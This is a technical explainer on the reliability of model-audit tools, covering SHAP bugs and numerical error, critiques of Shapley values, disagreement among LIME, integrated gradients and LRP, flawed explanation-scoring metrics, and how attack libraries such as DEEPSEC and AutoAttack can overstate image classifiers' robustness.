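Version 0.52.0 also made the GPU code check more strictly for categorical features, such as job title. Some XGBoost models that use these features now trigger an error because the code doesn't support them. The earlier check could miss such models, so an audit that ran without an error on an older version may have covered a model that SHAP's GPU code couldn't handle.

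The release notes give each repair a line or two. They don't include how large the errors were, how long they had been in the code, or which earlier results are invalid. The CleverHans team does identify invalid earlier results for its attack library. An auditor who used an affected version of SHAP would have to rerun the explanations to find out whether anything changed.

Since version 0.32.0, released in November 2019, SHAP's TreeExplainer has guarded against many of these faults by checking, by default, that the attributions and the average prediction add up to the model's output. A record sent down the wrong branch usually ends at a different value, so the check should often catch the error. But it runs only when the user explains the model's raw output.

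The check itself has had faults. Version 0.47.1 loosened tolerances that were too tight and fixed an integer overflow that made the check fail. False alarms encourage people to switch a check off. The developers of one project that builds on SHAP switched it off in some of their tests to get past an error, while noting that the resulting values might be inaccurate.

Correct values can also end up in the wrong place. Version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, changed SHAP's output for models with several outputs from a list with one table per class to a single three-dimensional array. This broke at least one tool that relied on the old format, as its users reported in *shap_values should be 2d, instead shape=(200, 21, 2)!*. The shape in that title would fit 200 records, 21 features and two classes.

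The change from a list to an array could also produce wrong results without an error message. Python counts from zero, so item 1 of the old list held every applicant's attributions for the second class, typically "shortlist". Item 1 of the new array holds the second applicant's attributions for both classes. A script that averaged item 1 to rank features could keep running but return results for one applicant instead of the whole sample.

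### Rounding error in deep trees

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, and some algorithms magnify the resulting rounding errors. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) found that the numerical error of the Linear TreeShap algorithm can be up to 10¹⁵ times larger than that of TreeGrad-Shap, the method the paper introduces. Linear TreeShap gains speed by treating each path through a tree as a polynomial, which requires inverting a matrix. For trees of depth 20, that matrix can already magnify small errors by a factor of more than 100,000.

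The SHAP library doesn't use Linear TreeShap, so the figure of 10¹⁵ doesn't apply to it. The figure is also the ratio of two errors, not the size of either. If the better method's error were 10⁻¹⁶, about the limit of standard double precision, an error 10¹⁵ times larger would be 0.1. That would ruin an attribution on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is far smaller than a reader might assume from the ratio.

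SHAP uses the older TreeSHAP algorithm, which has a milder version of the problem. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, trained models with increasingly deep trees on pictures of clothing. They measured how far the sum of the attributions was from the correct total, and found that TreeSHAP became unstable beyond a depth of 32. The algorithm adds and subtracts very large numbers whose difference is small, so rounding errors in the large numbers can be bigger than the result.

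Few audits will involve trees that deep. XGBoost limits trees to a depth of 6 by default, and rounding is a minor concern for a hiring model with such trees. Rounding matters more when trees grow without a depth limit, as they do by default in scikit-learn's decision trees and random forests.

XGBoost's developers have also accepted Wettenstein and colleagues' new method in place of TreeSHAP. Many SHAP users rely on this code, because TreeExplainer calls XGBoost's own implementation for path-dependent explanations of XGBoost models and returns its output. In their May 2026 paper, Wettenstein and colleagues expected the new method to be in the first XGBoost release after version 3.2.0, with the GPU version still in progress.

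The new method calculates the same Shapley value in a different way. Suppose each of the other features is known with probability p. A feature's average contribution is then a polynomial in p, and its Shapley value is the average of that polynomial as p goes from 0 to 1. In tree A, the first feature contributes 40 points when the second is unknown (p = 0) and 25 when it is known (p = 1). The polynomial is a straight line between these two values, so its average is 32.5, the same as before.

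For larger trees, the code evaluates the polynomial at eight chosen points and takes a weighted average. Apart from rounding, this is exact if no path through a tree uses more than 16 different features. For paths that use more, it is an approximation, but in the paper's tests the error was too small to appear in the single-precision output. The method ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on ordinary processors.

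The new code leaves the two-tree problem unchanged, because it computes the same path-dependent values more accurately. Wettenstein and colleagues note that these values can differ between equivalent trees, and attribute the rule's popularity to its efficiency. Upgrading XGBoost without upgrading SHAP changes the code that computes the attributions, so an audit report should record the version numbers of both.

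### Why a correctly computed score can still mislead

Joao Marques-Silva and several co-authors argue that SHAP scores would be misleading even with perfect code. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) showed that, for some classifiers, Shapley values give more importance to features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to provably relevant ones. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) later concluded in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that if the ranking of features can be inadequate in this way, using Shapley values in explanations is "unworthy of trust".

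Their simplest example has two features, each 0 or 1, and appears in Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*:

| First feature | Second feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The task is to explain the prediction of 1 for the record (1, 1). When the first feature is 1, the prediction is 1 whatever the second feature is, and changing the first feature changes the prediction. It therefore seems that the first feature should get all the credit.

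If all four records are equally likely, the expected prediction is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with only the first feature known, 1.25 with only the second known, and 1 with both known. The Shapley values are

- first feature: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0;
- second feature: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25.

The feature that determines the prediction scores 0, and the other feature gets all the credit. Learning the determining feature's value raises the expected prediction by 0.25 in one order and lowers it by 0.25 in the other, so the changes average to 0. A similar cancellation occurs in AIF360's average odds difference. A different rule for unknown features wouldn't change the scores, because these two features are independent and all three rules give the same expected predictions.

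The early examples could be dismissed as artificial because they were classifiers whose class labels had to serve as numbers, which real labels often can't. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) shows how to construct unlimited numbers of yes-or-no classifiers with the same problem, as well as models with numerical outputs. Some of these are smooth, so the problem doesn't depend on sudden jumps like those in the table. The misleading score can also be arbitrarily large. These results prove that the problem is widespread among possible models, but they don't establish how often it occurs in the models that companies use.

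Létoffé and colleagues quote other researchers' defence of SHAP, which admits its limitations but points to its "demonstrated effectiveness", to discoveries in leading journals and to more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. They respond that popularity can't establish rigour, and that the most significant conclusions drawn from SHAP should be reassessed. They also doubt that domain experts can vouch for SHAP's results, since checking a complex model's explanations by eye is error-prone. They are right that citations don't validate a method. A discovery that later experiments confirmed is better evidence, although those experiments support the discovery more than the SHAP score that suggested it.

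A better reply is that SHAP measures how each feature moves the expected prediction away from the average over all records, whereas Marques-Silva and his co-authors ask which features guarantee this particular prediction. The second feature matters to SHAP's measure because it determines whether the output is −0.5 or 1.5 whenever the first feature is 0. Both questions are legitimate, and the error is to read a SHAP score as showing whether a feature helps guarantee the prediction. But that reading is common, and earlier work on Shapley explanations encouraged it by interpreting a score of 0 as no contribution.

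*The Explanation Game* (2025), from Marques-Silva's group, keeps the Shapley formula but changes v(S), which becomes 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, the first feature then scores 1 and the second scores 0. The change also removes the two-tree problem, because trees with identical predictions get identical corrected scores, as *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) proves. For the record (1, 1) in issue 2345, neither feature alone guarantees a prediction of 100 but the two together do, so each scores ½ in both trees.

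The corrected scores also have limitations. A guarantee is all or nothing, so a rare exception counts as much as a common one. For numerical predictions, someone has to decide how large a change matters. The scores are never negative, because learning another feature can't undo a guarantee. They therefore can't show whether a rejected applicant's experience helped or hurt her, which is often what she wants to know.

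Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features under SHAP and under nuSHAP, their tool for corrected scores, on 11 datasets. The average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, between 0.31 and 0.37 for the Adult census data, and close to 0 for images of handwritten digits. In practice, then, the two definitions often rank features differently. These differences are errors in SHAP only if one already accepts the corrected scores as the standard.

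*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that repairing the mathematical problems of Shapley values introduces further complexity, such as the need for causal reasoning, and that Shapley values don't naturally suit what people want from an explanation. Li and colleagues point out that any summary that gives each feature one number discards information. For a model with 20 features, SHAP reduces all the values of v(S) to 20 numbers. They prove that, for some questions about which set of features does more to raise a prediction, no test based only on those numbers can be guaranteed to beat a random guess.

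An auditor can avoid the worst misreading, that a score of 0 means no influence, by changing the feature and running the model again. In the four-row example, changing the first feature from 1 to 0 moves the prediction from 1 to 1.5, although that feature's score is 0. An auditor can use the same test to check whether an applicant's recorded sex affected her rejection. The test needs no Shapley values and no rule for unknown features, but it doesn't detect other inputs that stand in for sex.

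## Disagreement among explanation methods and among the scores that rate them

An auditor who doubts a SHAP chart can run a second explanation method on the same prediction. If the two explanations agree, the result looks more reliable, but they often differ, and the toolkits that score explanations can rank them differently.

### How LIME works and what its user must choose

LIME, as described earlier, fits a simple weighted sum of the features to the model's predictions for altered copies of a record. Before fitting, it weights each copy by its closeness to the original, and a setting called the kernel width controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The fitted sum, g, is the one that minimises

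Σ weight × (model's prediction − g's prediction)² + a penalty for complexity.

The fitted coefficients are the attributions. The kernel width can reverse their sign. Suppose an applicant has ten years of experience, and LIME makes copies that differ only in experience:

| Years of experience | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

A narrow kernel that weights the three nearest copies equally and ignores the rest gives a slope of +0.025 per year. A wide kernel that weights all five equally gives −0.015. Both fits are correct, but the company would tell her that more experience helps if it used the narrow kernel and that it hurts if it used the wide one.

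The user also chooses the number of copies and the random seed. Runs with different seeds use different copies and so return different coefficients, although using more copies makes the difference smaller. By default, the LIME library sorts each continuous feature into four bins and explains the prediction using the applicant's bin rather than the exact value.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

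A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes as one feature changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives an example where the gradient at the input can mislead. If the output is 1 − e^(−5x), the curve is almost flat at x = 1, with a gradient of only 0.034, even though moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993.

Integrated gradients, one of the methods in Captum, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The attribution of feature i is

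(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average gradient for feature i along the line.

With a baseline of 0, this gives the full 0.993. Software approximates the average from a limited number of points, usually 20 to 300. With only five points, one at the end of each fifth of the line, the result would be 0.58. The attributions should add up to the output minus the baseline's output, so a user can detect this error by checking the sum.

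That check doesn't help with the choice of baseline. In another of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 1, so both pass the check.

Integrated gradients needs a model whose output changes smoothly, such as a neural network. A decision tree's output jumps at each split and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the method would be useless for the hiring model.

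### How often the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem" in 2022. According to Sarpong and Commey, they compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. (A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.)

A larger study found even less agreement, although it ranked written explanations rather than features. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) had language models answer multiple-choice questions and write five explanations of each answer. They calculated how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to each explanation, then ranked the explanations by how well the two sets of contributions matched. They did this separately with LIME and a version of integrated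 gradients, using Captum for both.

Across 10,880 commonsense questions, the two methods ranked the same explanation first about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. This is what chance would produce, although Admoni and colleagues call it moderate agreement. Two random rankings of five items put the same item first 20% of the time. If the 60% is an average overlap, it also matches chance, because two random sets of three out of five share 1.8 items on average, or 60%.

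Some of the mismatch may have come from the models, because the LIME and integrated gradients runs used different implementations of each model. For the larger model, the two implementations differed in accuracy on these questions (71% and 67%).

Admoni and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that matched their answers better. Training with LIME raised the average match, as measured by LIME, from 18.2 to 20.6 on a scale where 100 is perfect. When they trained on the same questions with integrated gradients instead, the average measured by LIME was 17.7. A developer could therefore improve explanations by one method's measure and see no improvement by the other's.

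### Separating a real change from noise

LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, both use random samples, so their results vary even when nothing else changes. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this variation before comparing how the two methods respond to a change in the data.

Patel trained a random forest on the Adult census data and then kept it fixed. Before passing each person's age to the model, Patel replaced it with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands of either equal width or about equal numbers of people. Patel used SHAP with three seeds and LIME with five to explain predictions for the same 120 people with and without this rounding.

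To measure the noise, Patel compared runs on the original ages that differed only in their seed. The median change in the age attribution was 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. On a common scale, LIME was about five times as noisy. The table divides the median change caused by rounding by each method's own noise:

| Age bands | SHAP | LIME | People whose predicted class changed |
|---|---|---|---|
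| 3, equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 | 5.8% |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 | 1.7% |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| 3, equal numbers | 17.0 | 1.15 | 1.7% |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 | 3.3% |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.8% |

Rounding changed SHAP's attribution by more than its noise, measured by comparing runs with different seeds, in all six conditions. It changed LIME's by more than LIME's noise only with three bands. With five or more bands, someone comparing two single runs of LIME couldn't tell the effect of rounding from the effect of a new seed. LIME still responded to the rounding, and Patel could detect small effects by using the same seed with and without rounding.

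A large ratio doesn't mean that a change matters. With ten bands of equal width, SHAP's ratio of 3.4 represented a change of 0.0012 in the predicted probability, or about a tenth of a percentage point. With three bands of equal width, the change was about two percentage points. More sampling would increase the ratio by reducing the noise, but it wouldn't make the change more important.

The ranking of features hardly changed under either method, and the top three usually stayed the same. Rounding would therefore matter little to a reader who wants a shortlist of important features, but it could matter to one who wants to know how much age contributed.

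SHAP's stronger response isn't a fault. Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, adding the rounding step is equivalent to rounding the ages of both the person and the background data before giving them to the original model. SHAP's attributions must also add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so they change whenever that difference does. In LIME, the constant term of the fitted line can absorb such a change.

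LIME's line also fit the forest's predictions only roughly. It typically explained about 55% of their variation around a person, but less than half in about a fifth of the explanations. The experiment covers one model and one feature, and doesn't test how often SHAP and LIME pick different features as most important.

### When two identical networks get different explanations

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with a neural network's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. At each layer, LRP divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. One common rule counts only positive contributions.

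Under that rule, two networks that compute the same function can get very different explanations. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, show this with a network in which some parts of a picture cannot affect the output. They add two neurons that sum the signals from those parts, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign. The two cancel, so the output does not change.

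Suppose the relevant part of the picture contributes 2 to the output, and the new neurons contribute +98 and −98. The output is still 2, but the positive contributions now total 100, so the rule assigns 98% of the credit to parts of the picture that have no influence. In Rao and colleagues' test, nearly all the credit moved to the irrelevant parts. Integrated gradients would be unaffected, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes.

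A developer is unlikely to add such neurons by accident, but routine engineering can also change LRP's result. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale signals. Developers can merge these layers into neighbouring ones without changing any prediction, but LRP may then distribute credit differently. Similarly, SHAP's path-dependent rule can distribute credit differently for two trees that make identical predictions.

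In another test, Rao and colleagues arranged four pictures in a grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the right picture. LRP with the same positive-only rule outperformed every other method, so a method can score high on such a test and still have the problem.

### Whether the methods should agree at all

Sarpong and Commey argue that explanation methods often measure different things, so their results need not agree. They say a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if both use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way. They advise first checking whether both methods share these settings and explain the same output, then measuring each method's approximation error with a longer run.

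Rao and colleagues provide some support for this. Researchers usually apply integrated gradients to a network's input and Grad-CAM, a popular method for image models, to its last layers. Integrated gradients scores much worse than Grad-CAM in the grid test when the methods are applied this way, but about as well when both explain the last layers.

The argument is sound for the two baselines in the multiplication example. It doesn't cover two runs of LIME that differ only in their seed, or LRP on two networks that compute the same function, because the question is the same in both cases. It also lets a company choose which question to answer. A rejected applicant wants to know why the model rejected her, but a chart headed "most important features" doesn't show which comparison produced the ranking.

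Agreement between methods can be weak evidence too. KernelSHAP is a form of LIME with a particular weighting and no complexity penalty. Both methods also test the model on artificial records, so they can share an error.

### How toolkits score an explanation

Some toolkits are meant to settle these disagreements by measuring the quality of explanations. Quantus offers more than 30 scores, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026). OpenXAI also scores explanations, but Seth, Rathore and colleagues (2025) question in *xai_evals* whether its results carry over to real settings, because it relies on synthetic data. Their own library, also called xai_evals, comes from AryaXAI, a company that developed one of the explanation methods the library can score.

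Many of the scores measure faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model does. A common one, the deletion score, works as follows:

1. Rank the features by their attributions.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value and record the model's new output.
3. Do the same with the next feature, and so on down the list.
4. Plot the output against the share of features replaced, and calculate the area under the curve.

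If the explanation has found the features that matter most, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area is better.

The result depends on the replacement value. Suppose a simple hiring model calculates

score = 0.10 + 0.04 × years of experience + 0.005 × test points.

An applicant with ten years and 60 points scores 0.80, and the average applicant has nine years and 30 points. One explanation ranks experience first, and the other ranks the test first:

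| Replacement value | Ranked first | After one deletion | After both | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Experience | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.425 |
| Zero | Test | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| Average | Experience | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.733 |
| Average | Test | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.678 |

With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 0.40 to experience and 0.30 to the test. With the average applicant as the baseline, it attributes 0.04 to experience and 0.15 to the test. Neither explanation is wrong. The first scores better if the scoring method replaces feature values with zero, and the second scores better if it replaces them with the average. A company that uses the same baseline for the explanation and the score will therefore tend to get a flattering score.

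Deletion also creates unusual records, such as an applicant with ten years of experience and no test points. The output may fall because the training data had no such records, whether or not the deleted feature was important. One alternative is to retrain the model without the top-ranked features and measure how much accuracy it loses. But retraining takes a lot of computation, and this method tests a new model instead of the one under audit.

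### Testing the scores

The scores often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey summarise work by Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular faithfulness scores correlate only weakly, and that one score's highest-ranked method is often another's lowest. Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single score is enough. They applied eight scores to explanations of a model's uncertainty and found that most scores ranked the methods consistently from sample to sample, but that agreement between methods was low.

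Scoring software can also have errors of its own. The technical report on xai_evals defines faithfulness for tabular data as the average of

|change in output when a feature changes| × |that feature's attribution|.

This can't be negative, but the report's sample result is −0.568. The report also defines complexity as the share of features with a non-zero attribution. That share can't exceed 1, but the sample result is 4.0. The sample data have four features, so the code probably returns a count. In both cases, the code evidently doesn't match the documentation.

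Some of the formulas wouldn't measure the quality of an explanation even if the code implemented them exactly. Doubling every attribution would double the faithfulness score. Another score, monotonicity, is the share of neighbouring feature pairs whose attributions have the same sign, so reordering the columns of the data could change it. Attributions of 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.2 score 2/3, but the same numbers in the order 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.2 score 0.

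For images, the report gives identical formulas for two scores, MPRT and average sensitivity. Neither formula includes the attributions, so every explanation of a given prediction would get the same score. The report expands MPRT as "Mean Pixelwise Robustness", but the research it cites uses the abbreviation for the model parameter randomisation test. That test replaces a network's weights with random values and checks whether the explanation changes, as it should if the explanation depends on what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation, which Captum offers, fails this test because its pictures look much the same after the weights are randomised.

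Seth and colleagues say that xai_evals uses Quantus to compute its image scores, so the errors may be only in the descriptions of the scores. An auditor who relied on the descriptions would still misread the results.

### When the developer wants a harmless explanation

Developers who control a model can also make its explanations look harmless. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate against real people while its LIME and SHAP explanations show no sign of it. This is possible because both methods test the model on artificial records, and it can behave differently on those. Patel cites earlier research showing that data preparation, such as grouping ages, can change SHAP's results even when the model stays the same, and that someone could use this to make a discriminatory model appear neutral.

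An explanation method that used only realistic records would be harder to deceive, but it would usually need a second model to generate them, and someone would have to validate that model too. Fairness rates calculated from real applicants' records don't have this weakness. Even if sex came last in every SHAP and LIME chart for the hiring model, those rates would still show the 20-point TPR gap between women and men.

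## Attack libraries and the measurement of robustness in image classifiers

Unlike explanations, the robustness of an image classifier has an agreed right answer. For a given perturbation budget, either some allowed alteration makes the model misclassify an image or none does. The model's label also shows whether an attack worked, whereas tests of language models usually need a judge. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is safe, because no attack library can try every possible alteration.

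### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. Attack A finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 90 images, and attack B finds them for 35. Both attacks succeed on 20 of the images.

| Attacks run | Images defeated | Images still correct | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30 | 60 | 60% |
| B only | 35 | 55 | 55% |
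| A and B | 30 + 35 − 20 = 45 | 45 | 45% |

A third attack could lower the 45% but not raise it, because an image counts as defeated once any attack succeeds on it. The true robust accuracy is therefore 45% or less, so a weak or faulty attack makes a model look safer than it is. The 55% in the hiring audit, which came from a single attack, is also an upper bound.

Averaging the two attacks would give 57.5%, which describes nobody's risk, since a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

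This assumes that the attack stays within its perturbation limit. Code that changed pixels by more than the limit would make the model look less robust than it is, but an auditor can catch that error by measuring the changes. The auditor can't detect missed adversarial examples this way, because the attack never produced them.

### How a gradient attack works and how it can fail

Most attack libraries include projected gradient descent (PGD). The model gives each class a score, and a loss function turns the scores into one number that rises as the model gets closer to a mistake. PGD then works as follows:

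1. Calculate the gradient of the loss for each pixel.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Bring back any pixel that has moved beyond the budget.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps.

A common limit for small colour photographs is 8/255, which means an attack may change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), makes the full change in a single step.

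PGD can fail because it takes too few steps, because the steps are the wrong size, or because the gradient is useless, a problem called gradient masking. With the usual loss function, cross-entropy, the gradient shrinks as the model's confidence in the right class approaches 100%. Suppose the right class scores 5 and the only other class scores 4, which gives a confidence of 73%. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted label, but the confidence is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds it to exactly 100%. The gradient is then zero, so PGD doesn't change the image.

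Two models that label every image identically can get very different robustness results. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) took a published model whose gradients were almost all zero and divided its scores by a constant. This left its labels unchanged, but the PGD attack began to work.

### DEEPSEC, an early warning

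In 2019 a leading security conference published DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Its developers had rewritten many known attacks to fit one interface. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each.

DEEPSEC reported that FGSM, the simplest of these attacks, made a handwritten-digit classifier misclassify 30.4% of images. In an unfinished draft of the critique, Carlini describes copying the classifier into the framework that CleverHans used and checking that the copy and the original agreed on every training and test image. The CleverHans version of FGSM fooled the copy on 61% of images, and the same altered images fooled the original at the same rate. The final critique omits this figure but gives 66% for Carlini's own reimplementation. DEEPSEC's figure implies that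 the classifier withstood the attack on about 70% of images, but the real share was below 40%.

Chance doesn't explain the gap. When Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so 61% is about four standard deviations above that average. Another attack, JSMA, also succeeded less often in DEEPSEC (76%) than in CleverHans (95%).

DEEPSEC's experiments had problems that correct code wouldn't have solved. It ranked defences by their average result over many attacks instead of their worst. It also generated its adversarial examples on an undefended model and then used them to test the defended ones. This measures whether those examples also fool a defended model, but not whether an attack made against the defended model would work.

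That design even made the weaker of two attacks look stronger. The weaker attack had a reported success rate of 39% against a defended model, compared with 16.3% for the other. But the 39% covered only the 134 images on which that attack had fooled the undefended model, so it represented about 52 successes, while the other attack succeeded on 163 of all 1,000 images.

In one of DEEPSEC's results, attack success fell when the perturbation budget rose from 0.2 to 0.6. A well-designed attack can't do worse with a larger budget, because every alteration allowed under the smaller one is still available. Any auditor can check for such a drop without a second library.

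CleverHans already had correct open-source versions of the attacks, and Carlini's main complaint about DEEPSEC's code is that the paper didn't compare its results with the results from those versions.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein tried to remove the user's choices with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as defeated if any of them succeeds, as in the "A and B" row of the first table.

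Two of the four are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD). It starts with steps twice the size of the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that rescaling can't affect, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image it is

−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest).

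Scores of 10, 8 and 5 give −2/5 = −0.4, as do scores of 1,000, 800 and 500. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so gradient masking doesn't stop it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defence papers, not counting defences that add randomness. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for four of the 49:

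| Model | Original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 2020 defence by Pang's group | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Certified digit model | 96.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 |

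An auditor who ran only the cross-entropy attack on the first model would have reported 89% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. Similarly, FAB found no adversarial examples for the second model. Most of the attacks gave similar results on the third model, which had been trained on adversarial examples.

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. By 2022 the leaderboard listed more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Accuracy under AutoAttack is only an upper bound on a defence's robust accuracy, so the leaderboard also gives the best known accuracy, which may be lower if someone has found a stronger attack. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) still described RobustBench as the most widely used standard benchmark in the field, but criticised it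 for leaving out ordinary models, which readers need in order to see how much a defence reduces accuracy.

Researchers sometimes shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the steps from 100 to 40 to save computing time. Its accuracies were about 0.5% above the leaderboard's. That difference is too small to affect a broad judgment about a well-behaved model, but it can change the order of two models with close scores. Leaving out a different attack could matter much more. For the second model in the table, the three gradient attacks without Square Attack might have left as many as 32% of images correctly classified, compared with 18.5% for all four attacks.

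AutoAttack's fixed settings stop a developer from choosing weak ones, but they also prevent the attack from adapting to an unusual defence. Croce and Hein recommend it as the minimal test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack, and a model that passes it may still fail a harder test.

### Indicators that an attack has failed

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed checks for whether an unsuccessful attack was working properly. Each check looks at how the attack ran, not only at whether it succeeded.

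| Warning sign | How the software detects it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Replace the troublesome part of the model with a smooth approximation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more on average within a tiny distance of the image | Average over many random copies |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned something else | Return the best point found |
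| Unfinished search | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
| Failed transfer | The alteration fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Design the attack for the whole defence |
| Failure without limits | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss function |

The last sign is especially clear because an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. An adversarial example therefore exists, and any failure to find one must come from the attack.

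Pintor and colleagues found the "silent success" fault in the PGD code of CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6, which they describe as the four most used Python attack libraries. PGD returned the last point it reached, even when an earlier point had fooled the model and the last one didn't. Comparing the libraries with each other would not have exposed the fault, because all four shared it. Comparing the code with PGD's update rule would not have exposed it either, because the rule describes how to move from one point to the next but doesn't specify which point to return.

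The effect could be large. The original attack on k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, left 67 of 100 images correctly classified. Silent success affected 23% of the images. If that means 23 of all 100, returning the best point would by itself have cut robust accuracy from 67% to 44%.

Pintor and colleagues then repaired the attacks on seven defences. Other researchers had already shown six of these defences to be weaker than first reported. The table compares three results for each defence, all on 100 images. The middle column shows the result from the better of AutoAttack's two APGD attacks.

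| Defence | Original attack | Better APGD attack | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of altered images | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% or 85% | 51% | 1% |
| Rejection of unfamiliar images | 75% | 2% | 3% |

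For four of the seven defences, running both APGD attacks would have worked about as well as the repair. The other three defences had random behaviour, noisy gradients or a step with no gradient, and these attacks still overstated their robustness by 12 to 50 points. Full AutoAttack, which adds two more attacks, might have come closer. The paper gives two figures for the original attack on JPEG compression.

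Pintor and colleagues also ran the two APGD attacks on six newer models, mostly from RobustBench. On every model, the unlimited-budget check failed for at least one of the ten images tested, and they conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. This goes a little far, because the check shows that the attack can get stuck, but not how many more images a better attack would defeat within the real budget. The test also left out two of AutoAttack's four attacks.

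But for one of the six, later results suggest that the alarm was justified. Both APGD attacks left that model with 90% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. In a 2024 benchmark, APGD could succeed on every image against a model trained by the same method, and the charts show the attacks together reducing accuracy to about zero by a perturbation of roughly 0.004. The benchmark tried many budgets, including very small ones, while the earlier test used one large budget, at which the attacks evidently got stuck. The two tests may also have differed in whether they let the model reject low-confidence images, so the comparison isn't exact.

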